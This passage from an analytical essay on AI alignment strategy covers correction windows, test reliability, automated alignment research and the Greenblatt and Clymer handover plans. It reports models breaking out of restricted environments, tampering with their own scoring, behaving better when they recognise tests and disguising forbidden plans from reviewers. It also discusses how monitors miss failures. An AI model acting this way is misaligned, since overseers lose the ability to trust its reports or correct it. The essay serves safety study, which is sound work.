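A developer that stops training during each correction avoids this problem but uses up its lead. If every correction took 46 days of lead, the two to nine months of lead in Greenblatt's Plan C would allow between one and six corrections. OpenAI continued some work during its summer pause, so each day of the pause probably set it back by less than a day.

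The count also includes corrections that fail. OpenAI had another containment failure within about three weeks of restarting its large run, so one long round of repairs had not made its systems secure. If half of all corrections left the fault in place, about four a year would succeed instead of eight.

### Whether the motive or the power comes first

The number of corrections people need depends on when AIs become hostile. If Shlegeris is right that AIs may start wanting to take over and become able to do it at different times, the useful time for corrections is between the two.

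If an AI starts plotting before it is able to win, people can try remedies in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between the two is three doublings of software. At the recent pace of about six doublings a year, the gap would last six months, long enough for about four 46-day corrections. If progress went four times as fast, it would last a month and a half, enough for about one. In the software-only takeoff, the gap would last six days if it covered the last three doublings, which is too short for even one correction.

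If the ability comes first, people can for a while get help from AIs that could defeat them but don't want to. Because these AIs can think quickly, a short gap loses less of its value, although experiments and human decisions would still take time. Shlegeris acknowledges that such AIs might not be useful for alignment research, even if they are better than people at most things. If the wish and the ability arrive together, people get neither benefit, and Yudkowsky's dragon argument applies most strongly.

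Developers can move both thresholds. Better monitoring and computer security raise the level of ability AIs need to take over, which leaves more time to study AIs that plot early. Better training might delay the plotting, but it could also teach AIs to hide it. The two thresholds would then seem to coincide even if AIs had been plotting for a long time, because developers wouldn't see the hostility until a takeover could succeed.

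Early plotters might also reveal themselves by trying to seize power when they have only a small chance of success. Kokotajlo considered this possibility, using the example of an AI that acts on a 1% chance, but thought it an even weaker hope than building fake opportunities realistic enough to fool an AI. An AI that cares about succeeding later has a reason to wait.

The failures of 2026 give some support to the hope of early warnings, because AIs took harmful and unauthorised actions well before they were able to overpower humanity. Yet in the incidents that Anthropic studied, it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Developers are getting practice at correcting AIs that cause harm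 in pursuit of a task, but they have had little practice with AIs whose goal is to defeat them.

Anthropic also showed that researchers can deliberately produce a worse version of a failure and study it safely. It trained a model on 80 of its flawed training tasks, which models could score well on by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Shlegeris hopes to study hostile aims in much the same way.

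### Whether tests would reveal it

Developers learn from a correction only if they can tell whether it worked. Some results from 2026 look like successes. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July break-in, and gave its models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. In Anthropic's re-creation of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

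These figures are less convincing because AIs can behave better in tests than elsewhere. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AIs for scheming, and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly. The models misbehaved much less afterwards, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, and recognising this made them behave better. Suppose an AI misbehaves in one real task out of ten, recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers would see it misbehave in 1% of tests, a tenth of the true rate.

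Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. Anthropic's partner had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, and it kept asserting this as contrary evidence accumulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

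The two newer models took harmful actions in the re-creation only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. They might have stopped in the real world, or they might have persuaded themselves that it was a simulation too. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the improvement from 80% to 30% applies outside its tests. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave this badly, partly because the company had never tried an exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution.

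Developers can also look for failures by reading a model's written reasoning, but this method can miss them. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads this reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the systems were simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

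*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that experts fear the model's more efficient design will bring closer the day when people can no longer follow how AI agents think. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and it also examines the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI is adding more monitoring of written reasoning for Astra, but that safeguard would lose much of its value if the experts are right.

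Agents may be able to avoid monitoring altogether. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

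In at least one case, testers caught a failure before release. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The previous version, Astra, had done very well on tests of exactly that kind, so the improvement had not carried over reliably. OpenAI could catch the failure because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved where testers could see it, which a scheming AI would try to avoid.

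### What automated researchers can speed up

AIs might be able to make each correction much faster. Anthropic researchers and colleagues tested this on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). For each fault, they chose a small open model with two to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and gave five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to improve it.

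The agents worked in a loop:

1. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research and a ranking of the methods tried so far.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. An automated monitor checked the agent's code. The rules forbade training on test data and copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
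5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if its general ability had dropped significantly.
6. The agent shared the result with the others and started again.

The score measures how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

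Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. No improvement on any one benchmark brings the score to zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one.

The agents improved the models on all ten faults. Their top-ranked methods also did better on an unseen benchmark than no training did. The method chosen for further testing kept its advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the faults in longer simulated conversations.

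Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak comparison. The researchers could not see a result and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

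Monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded them from the reported results. In most, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic warns that future models may be less open about cheating in their written reasoning.

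Another experiment was closer to the work AIs would do during the window. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could design only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The two models were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half of what Cunningham and colleagues associate with a doubling of efficiency, so the experiment shows little about AIs much more capable than the ones correcting them.

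If AIs could diagnose and fix a failure in 60 hours, the 46-day correction of July would shrink to eight and a half days, and 43 such corrections would fit in a year. But counted from when the behaviour emerged in May, the correction would still take more than 71 days, so only five would fit. OpenAI took at least 69 of those days to notice the behaviour. Automated researchers of this kind would have done little to shorten that delay, because they start from a fault that somebody has already identified and learned to measure.

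Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may appear only when an agent works for days at a time, so each experiment would take much longer than the half-hour training runs in the study. The study also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would normally want to do.

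Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think automated research could even make failures harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers might end up with a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of the AIs involved was scheming. This could happen because some questions have no clear test and human judgement on them is reliably poor, such as how well a good safety test result predicts how an AI will behave when it has a real chance to do harm, or how to combine many results that share the same assumptions.

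Training AIs to produce research that people approve of removes the mistakes people notice but leaves the ones they miss. AIs also make mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file in a way that reveals to the model under test what the researchers are testing for. Because copies of one model share the same training, a thousand of them may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

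Bowkis and colleagues argue that later experiments usually expose such errors in physics. Researchers can't depend on this with a dangerous AI, because a developer may act on an overconfident assessment before anyone finds the mistake. This objection is weaker for the ten faults in Chen's study, which used benchmarks to define success, and much stronger for hidden hostile aims, because people would have to judge whether any benchmark could detect them.

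Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could find failures sooner by training an AI on the history of earlier models. The AI would learn to predict from a model's training and abilities which new faults the next one would have, so developers could write tests before those faults appeared. This is still only a proposal, and it would work best for faults that resemble those of earlier models.

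## Whether trust holds through later generations of AI

Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data to repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After a handover, AIs would have to make corrections like this repeatedly, with nobody checking the result. The period in which AI must stay correctable ends when trustworthy successors exist, but those successors will build AIs of their own. If trust can fail at any later generation, people will have stopped looking for errors that are still just as likely.

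### The Basin of Good Deference

Greenblatt answers this question in the Redwood Research post on early handover with what he calls the Basin of Good Deference. AIs are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make the AIs they build better in all three respects, without any generation taking over or causing a catastrophe. The name compares the AIs to a ball that rolls towards the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on its slope. The first AIs in the handover could therefore have faults, as long as later generations removed them.

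Christiano had earlier proposed a similar basin for corrigibility alone, and *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning. An AI usually prefers successors that share its preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will persist, and will grow if later AIs also pass on their values imperfectly. A corrigible AI wants its successors to have the overseer's real preferences, so it has a reason to remove the distortion.

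A simple formula shows what a basin requires:

error in the successor = (share of inherited error left uncorrected × inherited error) + new error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first AIs have one unit of error, that each new generation adds another, and that AIs with more than five units no longer want correction. If no generation removed any inherited error, the fifth successor would no longer want correction. If each generation removed a tenth of the error it inherited, that would happen only one generation later. If each removed half, the error would never exceed two units. Trust therefore lasts only if the first AIs start with little enough error and every later generation removes enough of what it inherits.

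Greenblatt thinks AIs must be corrigible and also manage the situation well. Each generation must improve its successors' judgement, probably by more than ordinary capability training would. People cannot check whether AIs are doing this work properly, so it is hard to train them to do it. Greenblatt is unsure how the basin works, and only fairly confident that it exists. If it doesn't, people could hand over other work, but not the work of making later AIs trustworthy. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

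People could make lasting trust easier to reach by supplying skills that the first AIs lack. For example, they could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation was good enough to take over. This would work only until the AIs' other work became too fast for people to follow.

The AIs must also stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, while they learn more about themselves and exchange ideas with one another. One bad idea could spread through a population of similar AIs, so Greenblatt wants AIs that watch one another and whose values do not all drift in the same direction. He guesses that the hardest part is getting AIs that can safely match the top human experts for, say, a month, and that extending that to a decade would be easier, in which case most of the risk would come from the early generations.

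### Who does the correcting after the handover

The AIs in Greenblatt's plan stay corrigible after the handover, meaning they follow the orders of a chosen group of people, are honest with it, and let it change the document that sets out how they should behave. They do not manipulate the group, and they try to stop other AIs, including the ones they build, from manipulating it.

Before the handover, people look for faults in the AI, and it accepts their corrections. Afterwards, AIs look for faults in their successors, while people keep the authority to order a change or a shutdown. Every generation must still accept correction and build successors that do too. People would lose much of their ability to tell when to use their authority, so its usefulness would depend on how reliable the AIs' reports were.

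The AIs would also have to apply the idea of correction to situations that the people who came up with it never considered. An argument that is honest persuasion from an AI of human ability might be manipulation from a far more capable one. Greenblatt hopes that the AIs would settle such cases in good faith and ask people for help when it was useful. He accepts that their decisions might sometimes differ from what people would have wanted, because the answer can depend on values that people have not yet worked out. He still thinks an AI that pursues good outcomes directly and takes no orders would be substantially worse.

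### Replacing researchers in small steps

In February 2025, Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed making the handover in steps. He thinks human researchers should aim to replace themselves with trustworthy AIs instead of trying to align a superintelligence directly, because weaker AIs are easier to test. Those AIs could then build somewhat stronger ones and hand over to them in turn.

Clymer does not ask whether a handover would be safe in absolute terms. He asks whether it would be safer than continued human oversight, since people also make mistakes and leak secrets. He thinks it would be if the AIs met two conditions:

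1. They are more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires.
2. They are about as safe as they appear to be, and will stay at least as safe as those people until they finish the task.

To check the first condition, developers could question the AIs, watch their everyday work, and leave a year of safety research out of their training data to see whether they rediscover it. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that did all the engineering but wrote papers that the original authors rejected. Those agents would probably have failed.

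Clymer expects the second condition to be harder to verify. He argues that safe behaviour in tests should carry over to similar tasks unless the AI is pretending or someone has tampered with it. But the real task might amount to years of work, and developers could not run many tests of that length.

He therefore divides the distance into steps. In one illustration, developers build an AI that faithfully reproduces three months of Yudkowsky's work. Copies of it help create an AI that reproduces six months of his work, which helps create one that reproduces 12, and so on. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. Each AI only has to judge a successor whose tasks are twice as long as its own.

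Clymer also compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A small step nudges the ball, and the AIs repair the damage before taking the next one, but a large step could knock the ball out. He says he does not know whether alignment behaves like this, but he argues that the AIs could investigate the question as well as people could. This supports the claim that the AIs would do no worse than people, but not that either would succeed.

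The error formula shows when small steps help. Suppose developers take twenty steps that each add half a unit of error, instead of ten steps that each add one unit. If the AIs correct nothing, the total error is the same. If they remove half of the inherited error at every step, it settles at one unit instead of two. Small steps help because they give the AIs more chances to correct errors, so the plan depends on each generation finding a good share of them.

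### What one generation can know about the next

In the comments on Clymer's plan, Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI with trustworthy views on alignment. He imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest about its own mistakes and always gives the prize to someone who says the risk from AI is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges.

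He compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer replied that he would replace "controlling" with "creating". The three-month AI can keep the six-month AI under control during short tasks, but it then has to trust the six-month AI to build the next one. Clymer accepts that control does not last to the end of the chain, but argues that trust does.

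The plan's weak point is that each generation can test its successor only on work it can check, but then hands over work it cannot check. Trust on that work rests on the assumption that an AI that isn't pretending will behave similarly on a slightly harder task. Clymer therefore thinks human researchers' main job is to make sure the first AIs aren't pretending. Yudkowsky expected the chain to fail there, because an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous.

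Another commenter asked what developers would do if they caught an early AI planning to betray them, since retraining might mainly teach it to hide its plans. Clymer suggested that researchers study when pretence arises, and that after training against one detection method, they use a different one to check whether the pretence is gone. He agreed that this would be difficult.

An AI that isn't faking good behavior can also fail. One commenter imagined a kind and well-behaved musician who takes charge of an economy and ruins it. The musician's kindness was real, but the new job required skills that the old one did not test. Clymer replied that developers would test the AIs' skills separately, and that AIs trained to follow instructions would not have to settle new moral questions when the stakes were high. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a plan in which AIs build their own successors,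 because they would have to decide what the instructions meant in circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a broader objection by comparing AI developers to an engineer who must promise that a new cargo ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. Lake tests reveal leaks, but not what a storm does to rusted bolts. Engineers can allow for the storm because they can calculate the stresses and test each part separately. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes behaviour in distant situations.

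In the essay's analogy, the storm stands for the point when an AI has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. A person may drop a longtime habit after finally examining it, and an AI might stop accepting correction in the same way. The essay concludes that a slow takeoff is as bad as a fast one as long as developers can't see such faults or repair them properly.

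A commenter asked why the AI could not notice the change happening and warn its developers. Another pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts well before the final break. The essay's author granted that some changes in an AI would be gradual, but expected many to happen as soon as the AI considered the matter. The basin depends partly on who is right, because AIs can help repair a fault only if they report it while they still want to.

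### Counting generations

A step can fail because an AI with other goals builds successors that share them, or because a well-meaning AI misjudges alignment research that has no clear test. If one failure ends the chain, the chance that trust survives is:

(1 − chance of failure at generation 1) × (1 − chance at generation 2) × … × (1 − chance at the last generation)

The table applies this to three invented patterns, assuming that earlier successes do not affect the later chances.

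| Chance of failure at each generation | Trust survives 3 generations | 10 generations | 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% at first, halving each time | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% at first, growing by half each time | 95% | 27% | 0% |

If the chance of failure halves with each generation, the period in which AI must stay correctable can end. Nearly all the risk lies in the first few generations, so if people checked the first three well enough to catch and repair any failure, the risk from the next seven would be only about 1%. If the chance stays at 5%, the same checks would leave a 30% risk over the next seven generations, and the risk would keep growing after that. No extension of the period would make it safe to stop checking.

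The required length of the window is then measured in generations. Three generations would take three to six weeks if the AIs built a new one every week or two, as Greenblatt imagines they might after the handover, and three years if they built one a year. The slower pace is safer only if people or AIs use the extra time to make each step less likely to fail. If the extra time cut the chance of failure at each step from a constant 5% to 2.5%, trust would survive ten generations 78% of the time instead of 60%. If it made no difference to the failures that matter, as the cargo ship argument suggests, the figure would be 60% at any speed.

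People could not tell from early successes which pattern they were in, because three successes in a row are likely in all three patterns and most likely in the one that ends worst. Developers could learn more by planting faults in each new model and measuring what share of them the previous model finds. A rising share would be evidence of a basin, although people can plant only the kinds of faults they have thought of.

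Doubt about whether the basin exists matters more over more generations. Suppose the risk of losing trust starts at 5% per generation, with an 80% chance that it halves with each generation and a 20% chance that it stays at 5%. The chance that trust survives is then 84% over ten generations and 74% over fifty.

The AIs might not need many generations, since they could stop building successors once they could handle the other dangers, including rival AI projects. But Greenblatt warns that these dangers might also lead them to build an AI whose alignment they could not be confident of. Doing so might sometimes reduce the overall risk, for instance if only that AI could slow a rival down in time. A generation built for that reason would probably be more likely to fail.

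### If AIs never earn trust

Greenblatt mentions two alternatives to a lasting handover to AIs. People could pause AI development for several decades and do the alignment research themselves, or they could run human minds on computers. He thinks both are harder to achieve than a handover.

The ten-year slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A* is not a complete alternative, because it ends in a handover. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that the plan includes "keeping the whole thing reversible", so governments could presumably extend the pause if the AIs had not earned trust by then. But a pause replaces the risk at each generation with a risk each year that the agreement collapses. At the illustrative 5% yearly chance used earlier, an agreement would have only a 21% chance of lasting thirty years.

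People could use a long pause to change how they build AIs. In the one hopeful outcome that *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes, engineers, or the AIs helping them, realise they cannot find and fix faults well enough and push for a pause. Researchers then develop AIs whose beliefs and desires people can read directly. Later generations would still have to be trustworthy, but developers would have a better chance of seeing a fault before it mattered.

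Running human minds on computers means copying a brain in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did. The copies could work at the speed of AIs and make the judgements that people would not trust AIs to make. The *AI 2040* roadmap tentatively allows three to five years of AI-driven work for this, which might cost trillions of dollars and need government powers to speed it up. The roadmap describes the project as very hard for a government with a lead of one to three years and almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

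The roadmap suggests it might be best to make the AIs trustworthy enough not to scheme before using them for this project. That is a lower standard than a handover requires, because the AIs would not need good judgement about strategy or philosophy. A developer that could not meet even this standard would have to keep its AIs under direct control for the whole three to five years.

Greenblatt notes that emulated people would not be corrigible by default. He might accept them anyway if those in charge chose people of great integrity to copy. If the copies later built AIs more capable than themselves, they would face the same question about successors, with much more time to think about it.

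This option has a practical difficulty that a handover does not. A developer with a nine-month lead would not have time for a project of three to five years if it started only after its AIs had failed to earn trust. The project would have to start much earlier, before anyone knew whether the AIs would be trustworthy. The roadmap does not yet include a way to decide whether the technology is promising enough to justify that investment.
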